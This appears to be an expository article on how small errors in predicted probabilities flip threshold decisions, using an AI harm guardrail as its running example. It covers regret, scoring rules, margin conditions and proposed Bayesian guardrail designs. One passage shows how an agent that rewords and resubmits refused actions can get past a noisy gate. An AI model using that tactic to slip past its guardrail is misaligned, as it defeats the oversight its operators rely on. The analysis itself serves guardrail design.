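# How small distortions in predicted probabilities change the decisions that depend on them

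## How a predicted probability becomes a decision

A probabilistic prediction assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that will either happen or not, such as rain tomorrow, a blood clot within five years, or harm from a command that an AI agent is about to run. People who act on such a number often have only two options, so they need a cutoff. A doctor may treat every patient whose risk exceeds 10%. A guardrail, an automatic check on another system's actions or outputs, may block every action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds 1%. Close to the cutoff, an error of a fraction of a percentage point in the prediction can reverse the decision.

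The reference probability, p, is the one that an honest, fully informed use of the stated evidence would give. The predicted probability, q, is the number that the predictor reports and the decision rule uses. The distortion is the gap between p and q. It doesn't depend on the outcome, since an action with p = 0.01 can turn out to be harmful even when p is correct.

The meaning of p depends on the field. In weather forecasting and medicine, it is usually a long-run frequency. For example, a rain probability of p means that rain falls on a fraction p of days with the same evidence. In some proposals for AI guardrails, p is a Bayesian posterior, the degree of belief obtained by using Bayes' rule to update a prior (a starting assignment of probabilities to hypotheses) with data. Expected losses are calculated the same way under both interpretations.

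### Three scales for a distortion

- The additive distortion is q − p.
- The ratio distortion is q/p.
- The log-odds distortion is the log-odds of q minus the log-odds of p, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)).

The scales can disagree sharply about how large an error is.

| p | q | q − p | q/p | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.503 | 0.500 | −0.003 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
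| 0.012 | 0.009 | −0.003 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| 0.004 | 0.001 | −0.003 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.09 | 1.10 | +2.40 |

The first three rows have the same additive distortion. Near one half, it barely changes the ratio or the log-odds, but at p = 0.004 it understates the risk by three quarters. For small probabilities, the change in log-odds is almost exactly the logarithm of the ratio, so those two scales give the same information. They differ near 1. In the last row the ratio looks mild, but the chance that the event does not happen has dropped from 10% to 1%, and only the log-odds scale reflects a change that large. Expected loss is linear in probability, so the additive scale is the natural one for calculating the loss from mistakes.

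A predictor is calibrated when, among the cases where it predicts a probability of q, the event happens with frequency q. A calibrated predictor's q can still differ from p in individual cases. For example, a forecaster who announces the average frequency of rain every morning is calibrated, even though on some mornings the evidence supports a much higher or lower number.

### Deriving the threshold from two costs

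Suppose that refusing a harmless action costs a, allowing a harmful one costs b, and the two correct decisions cost nothing. Refusal is a mistake only if the action is harmless, which has probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is a(1 − p). Allowing the action has an expected cost of bp. Refusal is therefore cheaper when

bp > a(1 − p), which rearranges to p > a/(a + b).

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. At p = t the two actions have equal expected loss. Only the ratio of the losses matters, since doubling both leaves t unchanged. The formula can also help judge someone else's rule by showing the ratio its cutoff implies. A designer who picks a 1% cutoff is treating one allowed harm as equal to 99 needless refusals, and one who picks 10% is treating it as equal to 9.

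Correct decisions can have costs too. In that case, a is the extra cost of refusing a harmless action rather than allowing it, and b is the extra cost of allowing a harmful action rather than refusing it. Meteorology's version of the rule, the cost-loss model, has this form. The meteorologist Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it to Ångström in 1922. Protection against bad weather costs C whether or not the weather comes, and an unprotected user loses L if it does. Going without protection therefore costs pL on average, where p is the probability of bad weather, so the user should protect when p exceeds C/L. Protecting corresponds to refusing, so a is C and b is L − C.

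Most of the ratios Richardson collects from earlier studies are low: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Stephenson (2025) still uses the model in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*. He takes 1/10 as a typical ratio for users of weather warnings, and cites Murphy's papers of 1966 and 1977 as the early studies in this line of research.

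Users face different costs, which is a good reason to publish the probability and let them choose their own cutoffs. Richardson examined yes/no forecasts, made five days ahead, of whether more than a millimetre of rain would fall in a day. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the saving that perfect forecasts would have brought. Users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 saved nothing. Probabilities from an ensemble, a set of parallel runs of the weather model, helped a much wider range of users when each acted whenever the probability exceeded their own ratio. Anyone who builds a gate with a 1% threshold around a classifier that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" faces the same problem, because the classifier's built-in cutoff may suit quite different costs.

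Medicine uses a similar threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the classic model of Pauker and Kassirer, in which B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), which equals H/(H + B), the same formula with H for a and B for b. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added a diagnostic test as a third option, which required two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats above the upper one. An AI gate that can pass a doubtful action to a human reviewer has the same three kinds of option.

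One way the formula can fail is if the losses change with the probability. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that doctors often define a disease by the very outcome that treatment should prevent, as with a recurrent blood clot, and that the classic formula then counts this outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the losses. They instead take the underlying condition as certain and compare the patient's risk of the outcome with the harm of treatment divided by the fraction of outcomes it prevents. If a drug caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of recurrences, and patients minded the two equally, the threshold would be a 2.5% risk of recurrence. A guardrail designer can make the same mistake by assigning b to a vague category such as "dangerous command" after already reducing b to allow for the chance that a dangerous command does no damage. b has to be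 the loss from the same event whose probability the predictor estimates.

The derivation also assumes that only average cost matters. Stephenson considered a month of 30 daily forecasts of a hazard that occurs one day in 30, with a cost-loss ratio of 1/10. Expected loss was lowest when the system gave false alarms on 8% of the uneventful days. A user who wanted to limit the worst monthly totals did best with false alarms on 23% of those days. Someone who fears a ruinous run of losses should therefore act at a lower probability than a/(a + b) suggests, or use a value of b that already accounts for that fear.

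### Using q in place of p

Since p is unknown when the decision is made, the plug-in rule uses q in its place, refusing when q exceeds t and allowing otherwise. Richardson recommends this rule for calibrated forecasts, which he calls reliable. With such forecasts, the event happens with frequency q among all cases with prediction q, so the rule picks the action with the smaller average loss for that group as a whole. He would first correct a biased forecast by relabelling it. If harm follows 8% of the actions that a predictor scores at 5%, the gate should treat a score of 5% as 8%.

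Relabelling corrects group averages, but decisions in individual cases can still be wrong. A flip is a case in which the predicted probability q and the true probability p lead to different decisions because the threshold t lies between them. Even a perfectly calibrated predictor produces flips whenever it gives the same q to some actions with p above t and others with p below it.

### The Scientist AI guardrail

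*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a guardrail of this kind for AI agents. It uses Scientist AI, a proposed non-agentic system that explains data and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals. When another AI proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action leads to harm. If the estimate crosses a specified threshold, the guardrail raises a warning that can block the action. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the system was still under construction in November 2026.

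A later version of the design compares different quantities. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a Predictor trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior, with a guardrail that controls which of its answers leave the system, since releasing an answer can itself do harm. For each candidate answer the Predictor estimates the probability of a designated harmful event twice: once on the supposition that the system releases the answer (q₁) and once on the supposition that it abstains (q₀). The guardrail then computes

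Δ = ln(q₁/(1 − q₁)) − ln(q₀/(1 − q₀)),

counts a negative result as zero, and withholds the answer if Δ reaches a cutoff α.

This rule can lead to quite different decisions from a cutoff on the probability itself. With α = 0.1, the guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it raises the chance of harm from 0.1% under abstention to 0.12%, because Δ is 0.18. It releases an answer that raises the chance from 20% to 21%, because Δ is 0.06, even though this adds 50 times as much probability of harm. Expected cost depends on the additive increase, so α cannot be derived from a and b as t can. The two rules are equivalent only when the baseline is fixed. For example, if abstaining leaves a 0.1% chance of harm, a cutoff of α = 2.31 is the same as a threshold of 1% on q₁. The rule also relies on the assumption that abstaining is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues say that the threshold needs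 a separate analysis where abstaining carries its own risks.

The reference probability for this guardrail is the posterior, Pₙ, which Bengio and colleagues get by conditioning a prior over causal models of the world on a fixed dataset. They train the Predictor to match Pₙ and distinguish it from P*, the unknown distribution that actually generates events. Pₙ is a practical target because the prior and the data determine it, so the training objective can have its only minimum there, and more computation should bring the Predictor closer to it. Closing the gap between Pₙ and P* requires more or better data. Using P* as the reference would also count plain ignorance as distortion, whereas the design allows an honest predictor to be mistaken, provided that its answers depend on the evidence and not on the effects those answers will have.

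The total error of a prediction therefore has two parts:

q − P* = (q − Pₙ) + (Pₙ − P*).

Only the first part is distortion in the sense used here. Suppose the threshold is 0.01, the evidence supports 0.008 and the true chance of harm is 0.02. A predictor that reports 0.008 has no distortion and causes no flip, but the gate still allows a dangerous action. The paper's safety argument does not cover harm from this kind of error. It also leaves open whether the dataset contains enough information about the relevant hazards, so anyone relying on such a guardrail has to establish that separately.

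*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) includes a toy experiment that compares decisions based on an estimated probability with decisions based on the true one. A simulated agent chose repeatedly among ten options whose average rewards depended on a hidden list of zeros and ones. A reward above a set limit counted as an explosion and ended the episode. One guardrail rejected any option whose posterior probability of explosion exceeded a threshold C. A "cheating" guardrail used the probability under the true hidden list instead. When C was small, there were no explosions, or almost none, under either guardrail. When C was larger, explosions were frequent under the posterior guardrail, and the agent generally earned less than it did under the cheating one.

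Even the cheating guardrail, which had access to the truth, allowed many explosions at C = 0.1 because that threshold was too high. An episode could last 25 steps, and a 10% risk at every step gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

That experiment could compute its posteriors because its world was tiny. A real guardrail would use a trained neural network, and the 2024 paper lists the network's errors as an open problem. The 2026 paper proposes using the plug-in rule, applying the threshold to the Predictor's output instead of Pₙ, with a margin matched to the approximation error to allow for distortion.

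### A running example

A gate reviews 10,000 proposed actions a day. Refusing a harmless action counts as a loss of 1 unit and allowing a harmful one as a loss of 99, so the threshold for refusal is t = 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01. The probability p is a long-run frequency, so about 12 of every 1,000 actions with p = 0.012 would do harm if the gate allowed them.

Of the 10,000 actions a day, 500 (5%) have p spread evenly between 0.005 and 0.015. The density in this band is 0.05 / 0.01 = 5 per unit of probability, so any slice of it 0.001 wide holds 0.5% of all actions, or 50 a day.

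Suppose an action has p = 0.012 and the predictor gives it q = 0.009. Refusing it has an expected loss of 1 × 0.988 = 0.988 units, and allowing it has an expected loss of 99 × 0.012 = 1.188 units, so the gate should refuse. But the plug-in rule allows the action because 0.009 is below the threshold of 0.01. This mistake adds 0.2 units of expected loss. The same distortion of −0.003 would not change the decision for an action with p = 0.05, since 0.047 is still far above the threshold. If the predictor had instead given the first action q = 0.30, which is 25 times too high, the gate would still have correctly refused it.

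## What a flipped decision costs

In the running example, wrongly allowing an action with p = 0.012 adds 0.2 units of expected loss. The same subtraction works for any pair of costs. Since a = (a + b)t, the difference in expected cost between allowing an action and refusing it is

bp − a(1 − p) = (a + b)p − a = (a + b)(p − t).

When p is above t, this is the regret from wrongly allowing the action. When p is below t, the difference is negative and its size is the regret from wrongly refusing. In both cases,

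regret of a flip = (a + b) × |p − t|,

which for the gate is 100 × |p − 0.01|. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) proves the same formula for costs that add up to 1.

The predicted probability q determines whether a flip happens, but it doesn't affect the size of the regret because it doesn't appear in the formula. For an action with p = 0.012, predictions of 0.009 and 0.0001 both lead to a regret of 0.2.

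Regret is an average over outcomes. If the gate wrongly allows 1,000 actions with p = 0.012, the total regret is 200 units. About 988 of the actions turn out fine, so a reviewer who looked only at outcomes would approve of nearly all these mistakes.

### Why the easiest flips cost the least

A distortion flips a decision only if it moves q across the threshold, so it must be at least as large as the distance from p to t. The regret is therefore never more than (a + b) × |q − p|. A distortion of −0.003 can make the gate wrongly allow actions with p between 0.01 and 0.013, with a regret of at most 0.3 units each. Wrongly allowing an action with p = 0.05 has a regret of 4 units, but requires a distortion of at least 0.04 in size.

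A predictor that understates every probability by 0.002 leads to the same decisions as an accurate predictor with its cutoff at 0.012. The flipped actions have p between 0.01 and 0.012. If their probabilities are evenly spread, their average regret is 0.1. Doubling the understatement doubles both the width of this range and the average regret inside it, so the total loss quadruples. The graph of loss against cutoff is a parabola that is lowest at t and nearly flat around it.

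Decision theorists call this the flat maximum because they usually plot expected gains instead of losses. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) studied it in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* because psychologists were paying experimental subjects to respond accurately and assuming the payments controlled the responses. In one of their examples, a subject judges which of two objects is brighter and earns one cent for each right answer. The best cutoff is a probability of one half. If all probabilities are equally common, any cutoff between 1/4 and 3/4 loses at most about 8% of the best possible expected earnings. Even picking a new cutoff at random on every trial loses less than 12%.

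They concluded that payoffs are a weak way to instruct subjects, who lose little by ignoring them. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argues that the same insensitivity is useful, because when several models lead to almost equally good decisions, an organisation can choose the one that is cheapest to build and easiest to use.

The percentages, however, depend on what counts as zero. If the experimenter instead pays half a cent for a right answer and charges half a cent for a wrong one, a cutoff of 1/4 still loses a sixteenth of a cent per trial, but this is now 25% of the best expected earnings. The 8% figure also comes from a task with equal costs and a threshold of one half. At the gate, the flip at p = 0.012 raises the expected cost by 20%, from 0.988 to 1.188 units. When t is small, wrongly allowing an action raises the expected cost by roughly the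 percentage by which p exceeds t, so a tiny additive error can be large in relative terms.

### When a flip near the cutoff is expensive

A flipped decision near the cutoff makes little difference only if the two actions have equal expected cost at the cutoff. A cutoff set by law, habit or a copied default may be somewhere else. Suppose the gate's costs still imply a threshold of 0.01, but company policy is to refuse actions only above 0.10. At p = 0.10, allowing an action has an expected cost 100 × 0.09 = 9 units higher than refusing it, so a tiny error that flips the decision can do substantial harm or good. If the predictor reports 0.099 for an action with p = 0.101, the gate allows it and the expected cost rises by 9.1 units. If the predictor reports 0.101 for an action with p = 0.099, the gate refuses it and the expected cost falls by 8.9 units. One way to check a cutoff is to ask the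 people responsible for it whether they would be indifferent between the two decisions at that probability.

Regret is also proportional to a + b, so it grows with the stakes. If the gate's a and b were both a million times larger, the threshold would stay at 0.01, but the flip at p = 0.012 would cause a regret of 200,000 units. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards recognised this limit to their argument. One percent of a billion-dollar decision is still ten million dollars. If only the harm, b, grows, as with a possible catastrophe, the threshold also falls. With a = 1 and b = 999,999, the threshold is one in a million, and an understatement of 0.001 can cause a regret of up to 1,000 units. At the original gate, the same understatement causes a regret of at most 0.1 units.

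Flips can also accumulate in one direction, even when the predictor's errors are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who choose options by their estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased, because they tend to choose options whose estimates happen to be too high. A gate has a similar problem if an agent can reword a refused action and submit it again. Suppose p = 0.012 and each wording independently gets a prediction of 0.009 or 0.015 with equal probability. The gate allows a single attempt half the time, but the chance that it allows at least one of five attempts is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%.

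Wrongly allowing an action and wrongly refusing one both add to regret, but their effects on the amount of harm partly cancel. Wrongly allowing 1,000 actions with p = 0.012 causes about 12 harms, while wrongly refusing 1,000 actions with p = 0.008 prevents about 8. If every flipped decision wrongly allows an action, nothing offsets the 12 harms. This difference matters most to someone who fears a ruinous amount of total harm, because the regret formula measures only average loss.

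Finally, the formula measures only the decision-maker's loss, but other people may gain from the action. If a contractor earns 5 units whenever the gate allows an action, a flip at p = 0.012 gives the contractor 25 times as much as the gate's owner loses. As p approaches the threshold, the owner's loss shrinks towards zero, but the contractor still gains 5 units. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards similarly expected other motives to guide subjects' choices in experiments with flat payoffs. A subject with little money at stake might try to save effort, or prefer being right often to earning the most.

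### Scoring rules as sums of threshold decisions

The flat maximum also affects the scores that developers use to train and compare predictors. A scoring rule calculates a penalty from a prediction and the outcome. The rule is proper if reporting p gives the lowest expected penalty. The Brier score is (q − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Log loss, a standard training loss for classifiers, is −ln q when the event happens and −ln(1 − q) when it doesn't.

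Both scores are weighted sums of the losses from many threshold decisions. Each threshold s between 0 and 1 has its own gate, and all the gates use the same prediction q. Gate s has a loss of s when it refuses a harmless action and 1 − s when it allows a harmful one. Because these two losses add up to 1, the gate's threshold is exactly s, and a flip there has a regret of |p − s|. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example with s = 0.1, where the loss is 0.1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 for being without one in the rain. If the chance of rain is 12% and the forecast is 9%, leaving the umbrella at home has a regret of 0.02.

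Now give gate s a weight w(s) and add up the weighted losses. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) shows how this produces the Brier score, which corresponds to a weight of 2 at every threshold:

- If the event doesn't happen, every gate with s below q has refused wrongly. The total is the integral of 2s from 0 to q, which is q².
- If the event happens, every gate with s at or above q has allowed wrongly. The total is the integral of 2(1 − s) from q to 1, which is (1 − q)².

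With a weight of 1/(s(1 − s)), the same two integrals give −ln(1 − q) and −ln q, which is log loss.

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues explain in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) that every proper scoring rule for yes/no events has this form, apart from some technical exceptions. They trace the result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and to Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). Proper scoring rules therefore differ only in how they weight the thresholds. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that if the weight is positive almost everywhere, p is the only report that minimises the expected penalty.

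Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) use a closely related building block, the V-shaped loss, in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*. For a threshold v, it equals −(y − v) when the prediction is above v and +(y − v) when it is below. A flip then has a regret of 2|p − v|, as it would at a gate whose two costs add up to 2. They prove that a weighted average of finitely many V-shaped losses and constants can approximate any bounded proper loss as closely as desired. Their result doesn't cover log loss, which is unbounded, but the integral above does.

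Averaging over outcomes gives the excess penalty for reporting q instead of p:

excess = the integral of |p − s| × w(s) over all s between q and p.

Only gates with thresholds between q and p flip, so only they contribute to the extra expected loss from predicting q instead of p. Moving a prediction toward p therefore never makes a proper score worse on average.

A single score combines the regret at the threshold a user cares about with regrets at thresholds that may never be used, and two proper scores can rank the same pair of models differently. Ehm and colleagues propose plotting each model's average loss against the threshold s, in a plot called a Murphy diagram. Someone building a 1% gate can compare the models at s = 0.01. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) points out that, for a given outcome, the loss at a threshold depends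 only on which side of it the prediction falls, so the evaluator doesn't need the exact probabilities. The evaluator still needs the outcomes, which are usually unknown for actions that the gate refused.

Probabilities can differ widely and still lead to the same decision at a given threshold. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for combining two probability reports. Given reports of 0.3 and 0.8, the formulas returned values from 0.55 to 0.86, and four of them led to the same decision at a threshold of 0.5. If a change in costs moved the threshold to 0.7, some of those decisions could differ.

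### The log loss of one flip

For log loss and a prediction below p, the excess is the integral of (p − s)/(s(1 − s)) from s = q to s = p. This works out to

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

The gate allows an action when q equals the threshold exactly, so the smallest distortion that flips an action with p = 0.012 is a report of q = 0.01. The excess log loss is

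0.012 × ln(0.012/0.01) + 0.988 × ln(0.988/0.99) ≈ 0.002188 − 0.001998 = 0.00019 nats.

Even a perfect predictor has an expected log loss of about 0.065 nats on this action, because the outcome is uncertain. The flip adds 0.3% to that. Tammet and colleagues also describe excess log loss as slower growth in a gambler's wealth. Suppose two gamblers repeatedly divide all their money between an event happening and its not happening. One bets 1.2% on the event, matching its true probability, and the other bets 1%. The second gambler would typically take about 3,650 rounds to fall to half the wealth of the first.

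The next table shows the least excess log loss that makes the gate wrongly allow an action, for several values of p.

| p | Regret (units) | Least excess log loss (nats) | Regret per nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 0.1 | 0.000049 | 2,040 |
| 0.012 | 0.2 | 0.00019 | 1,050 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.0039 | 256 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.041 | 97 |

The regret from a flipped decision grows in proportion to the distance between p and the threshold t, while the least excess log loss needed to flip it grows roughly with the square of that distance when p is close to t. A fixed amount of excess log loss can therefore cause the most total regret when it comes from very small distortions to many actions just above the threshold.

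Averaging over all actions makes these distortions even harder to see. Suppose 100 of the day's 10,000 actions have p = 0.012 and the predictor reports 0.01 for each. The gate wrongly allows all 100, for a total regret of 20 units, but the average log loss rises by only 0.0000019 nats per action. Reporting 0.3 for a single action with p = 0.5 adds 0.087 nats to the total log loss, about as much as 460 of these flips, yet the gate refuses that action either way. Training that minimises average log loss would therefore reduce the loss more by correcting this one harmless error than by correcting all 100 flips.

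The Brier score is even less sensitive to flips at low thresholds. Reporting 0.3 instead of 0.5 adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score, as much as 10,000 of the flips at p = 0.012 would add together. Log loss is more sensitive to these flips because its weight is about 101 at a threshold of 0.01 and only 4 at one half, while the Brier score weights both equally. Some common measures, including the AUC, don't let the user choose the weights. The AUC measures how well a model ranks cases. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), Hand showed that the AUC of a calibrated classifier averages over a particular, undesirable distribution of cost ratios.

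*Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes choosing unequal weights based on what is known about the clinical costs. A gate designer could similarly put more weight on thresholds around 0.01, so that flips there count for more relative to errors elsewhere. Small distortions would still add little to the score. For any smooth weight, a small distortion adds approximately ½ × w(p) × (q − p)², so halving the distortion cuts the penalty to a quarter. Multiplying the whole score by a constant doesn't help, because the penalty for every other error grows by the same factor.

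## Counting the cases close to the threshold

A small distortion flips a decision only if p is already close to the threshold t, so the total loss depends on how many cases lie there. Statisticians limit that number with a margin condition. For some constants C and α, and for every distance x above zero,

share of cases with 0 < |p − t| ≤ x is at most C·x^α.

Cases with p equal to t don't count, because both actions then have the same expected cost. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (Singh and Khim, 2021) credits Mammen and Tsybakov with introducing the condition in 1999 for a threshold of one half.

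The exponent α describes how quickly cases thin out towards the threshold:

- With α = 0, the limit is the same at every distance. Any set of cases satisfies it with C = 1, so it gives no information.
- With α = 1, halving the distance halves the limit. This fits cases that have a roughly even density around t.
- With α = 3, halving the distance cuts the limit to an eighth, so cases very close to t are rare. An infinite α means that there is an empty gap around t.

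Values between 0 and 1 allow crowding. With α = 1/2, halving the distance lowers the limit by only 29%.

In the running example, the density near the threshold is 5 per unit of probability on each side, so the share of actions within x of 0.01 is 10x. The gate therefore has C = 10 and α = 1. This holds only up to x = 0.005, where the band ends, but a bound for distortions of up to δ requires the condition to hold only up to x = δ.

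### From the largest error to a bound on regret

Suppose |q − p| is at most δ in every case.

1. In a flip, t lies between q and p, so |p − t| ≤ |q − p| ≤ δ.
2. Every flip that costs anything is therefore among the cases with 0 < |p − t| ≤ δ. Their share is at most C·δ^α.
3. Each flip has a regret of (a + b)|p − t|, which is at most (a + b)δ. The average regret per case is therefore at most (a + b)·C·δ^(1+α).

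The exponent is 1 + α because a smaller error reduces both the number of flipped decisions and the largest loss each one can cause. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) prove this bound in *Fast Learning Rates for Plug-in Classifiers* for a threshold of one half and a loss of 1 for either kind of wrong decision.

At the gate, an error of up to 0.001 can change the decision on actions with p between 0.009 and 0.011. About 100 actions a day fall in this range, and their average distance from the threshold is 0.0005. A wrong decision on one of them therefore has an average regret of 0.05 units, and the total is at most 5 units a day. The general bound is 10 units because it treats all 100 actions as if they were the full 0.001 from the threshold.

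| Largest error δ | Most flips per 10,000 actions | Most total regret (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.002 | 200 | 20 |
| 0.005 | 500 | 125 |

Doubling δ doubles the number of flipped decisions and quadruples the regret. These totals occur only if the predictor understates every risk just above the threshold and overstates every risk just below it. If it instead understates every risk by 0.001, only 50 decisions flip and the regret is 2.5 units.

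### When only the average error is known

Developers can rarely guarantee a largest error. They are more likely to know an average, and averages give weaker bounds.

If the mean absolute error is ε, the average regret is at most (a + b)ε, because no flip adds more than (a + b)|q − p| to the total. The margin condition doesn't tighten this bound. For example, suppose a predictor is exactly right about the 9,500 actions outside the band, and its errors on the 500 inside are just large enough to flip each decision. Its mean absolute error is only 0.000125, but it causes 125 units of regret, the most possible under the bound. If none of its errors exceeded 0.001, it could cause at most 5 units.

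Knowing the mean squared error, m, is somewhat better. Pick any distance x and treat the flips on either side of it separately. Flips within x of the threshold contribute at most (a + b)√(m·C·x^α), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A flip further away requires an error larger than x, so |q − p| is less than (q − p)²/x, and these flips together contribute at most (a + b)m/x. The x that minimises the sum gives a bound proportional to

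m^((1+α)/(2+α)).

When α = 1, this is m^(2/3). Halving the root-mean-square error then divides the bound by about 2.5, whereas halving the largest error divides its bound by 4.

In a simulation, Singh and Khim predicted a rare event by averaging the outcomes of similar training cases. In one setting the event was unlikely everywhere, and in the other it was nearly certain in one tiny region. As the training data grew from 100 to 10,000 cases, the average error shrank in both settings, but the largest error and the decision loss shrank only in the setting without the tiny region. They measured decision loss with the F1 score, which ignores correctly dismissed non-events, so a small region full of events had more influence than it would if they had added up the losses from individual decisions.

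### How quickly regret falls with more data

The margin condition became important in statistics because it explains why some classifiers learn quickly. Without it, the guaranteed regret usually falls no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. By 2005, researchers had shown that the condition allows faster rates for empirical risk minimisation, which picks the decision rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data and needs no probabilities. That work suggested the conjectures that 1/n is the fastest possible rate and that plug-in rules generally learn more slowly than empirical risk minimisation.

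Audibert and Tsybakov refuted both. They assumed that p varies smoothly with d features of the case, with smoothness β (roughly the number of derivatives), and that the training data cover the relevant range of features without thin patches. They then constructed a plug-in rule whose average regret is at most of order

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

The regret falls faster than 1/√n when αβ is greater than d/2, and faster than 1/n (a "super-fast" rate) when (α − 1)β is greater than d. If no cases lie within some fixed distance of the threshold, the regret can fall exponentially.

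The proof divides cases into near and far in the same way. Near the threshold, the margin condition limits the number of decisions that flip. Further away, a decision flips only if the error is large, and for suitable estimators the probability of an error in any given case falls exponentially with the square of the error's size. A bound on the average error alone would not show that large errors are this rare.

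They also proved that for αβ ≤ d no classifier can achieve a better exponent across all the problems that fit these assumptions. If the data may be sparse in some regions, the best possible rate is n^(−(1+α)β/((2+α)β+d)), which is always slower than 1/n.

The super-fast rates are of little use for a gate that receives a continuous range of actions, because they cannot occur when p crosses the threshold in a region that the data cover well. The ordinary improvement from a margin condition is still substantial. With two features, β = 2 and α = 1, ten times as much data divides the bound on regret by 4.6, compared with only 2.2 without a margin condition.

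None of this means that plug-in rules are better in general. Audibert and Tsybakov attribute the difference mainly to different assumptions. They assume that p is a smooth function of the features, while earlier work on empirical risk minimisation assumed a simple boundary between the two decisions.

### Other thresholds and other kinds of decision

Singh and Khim state the margin condition around any threshold and use it to bound the loss on many performance measures. Their bound contains δ^α instead of δ^(1+α), because a flip counts in full under measures such as F1, even when p is very close to t. The bound also has a term of order √(log n / n) for choosing the threshold from data, which is unnecessary for a gate whose threshold is calculated from known costs.

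Low thresholds usually go with rare events, for which the number of training examples can be misleading. Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2023), in *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification*, studied classifiers that predict an event when its probability exceeds its overall frequency, r. They improved the earlier error bound, of order 1/(r√n) for n training examples, to order 1/√(nr), and to order 1/(nr) under a further condition on the losses. The new bounds depend on nr, the expected number of rare cases. With 10,000 examples and r = 1%, nr is only 100, and the three bounds are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithms.

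In treatment choice, the expected benefit of treating a person replaces p − t, and the margin condition limits how many people have a benefit close to zero. Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, traces this version to Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), who showed that regret can fall at about n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)). Mandal proves the same rate for the worst case over a set of populations that differ from the training population by a limited amount, provided the margin condition also holds in the worst-case population. That requirement matters for a gate because a new kind of task could bring many more borderline actions.

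Crippa (2024), in *Regret Analysis in Threshold Policy Design*, studies rules that treat everyone whose score exceeds a cutoff chosen from experimental data. Regret is proportional to the square of the error in the cutoff, as it was for the flat maximum. Choosing the cutoff that did best in the sample gives regret of order n^(−2/3), Kitagawa and Tetenov's rate for α = 1. Smoothing the sample results before choosing improves this to n^(−4/5) if the effect of treatment varies smoothly enough with the score. On data from a job-training experiment, the first method's cutoff would give training to 83% of unemployed workers and the second's to 79%.

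*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) achieves fast rates for ordinary treatment rules without the usual margin assumption. As an intermediate step, it uses a method that may decline to choose a treatment.

Some decisions have many options, such as choosing a delivery route when travel times are uncertain. For these, *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) replaces |p − t| with the difference in expected cost between the best option and the next best. It compares predicting the costs and then optimising with training a model directly on the cost of its decisions. With a correctly specified model, the regret from predicting first can fall as fast as n^(−(1+α)/2), compared with n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) for direct training. In a simple simulation with α = 1, the measured exponents were −1.02 and −0.67, close to the theoretical −1 and −2/3. On a 5 × 5 road grid,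 direct training did better when the costs were predicted with a linear model that was too simple, but predicting first did better with a flexible model.

### Estimating the density from logged predictions

C and α depend on p, which nobody observes, so a designer has to start with the logged predictions. The simplest way to estimate the density of q at the threshold is to count the actions with q within h of it and divide by 2h times the total number of actions. Suppose the gate reviews 70,000 actions in a week and 700 of them have q between 0.009 and 0.011. The estimated density is 700/(70,000 × 0.002) = 5 per unit of probability, and C is twice that. The count has a random error of √700 ≈ 26, or about 4%. A narrower window measures the density closer to the threshold but contains fewer actions, so the estimate is noisier.

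Counts of predictions within two distances of the cutoff give an estimate of α. If doubling the distance from 0.001 to 0.002 raises the count from 700 to 1,400, α is log₂(1,400/700) = 1. If the count rises only to 900, α is about 0.36, so predictions are concentrated around the cutoff. These counts require a decision log that includes refused actions, because a log of only the actions taken covers one side of the cutoff.

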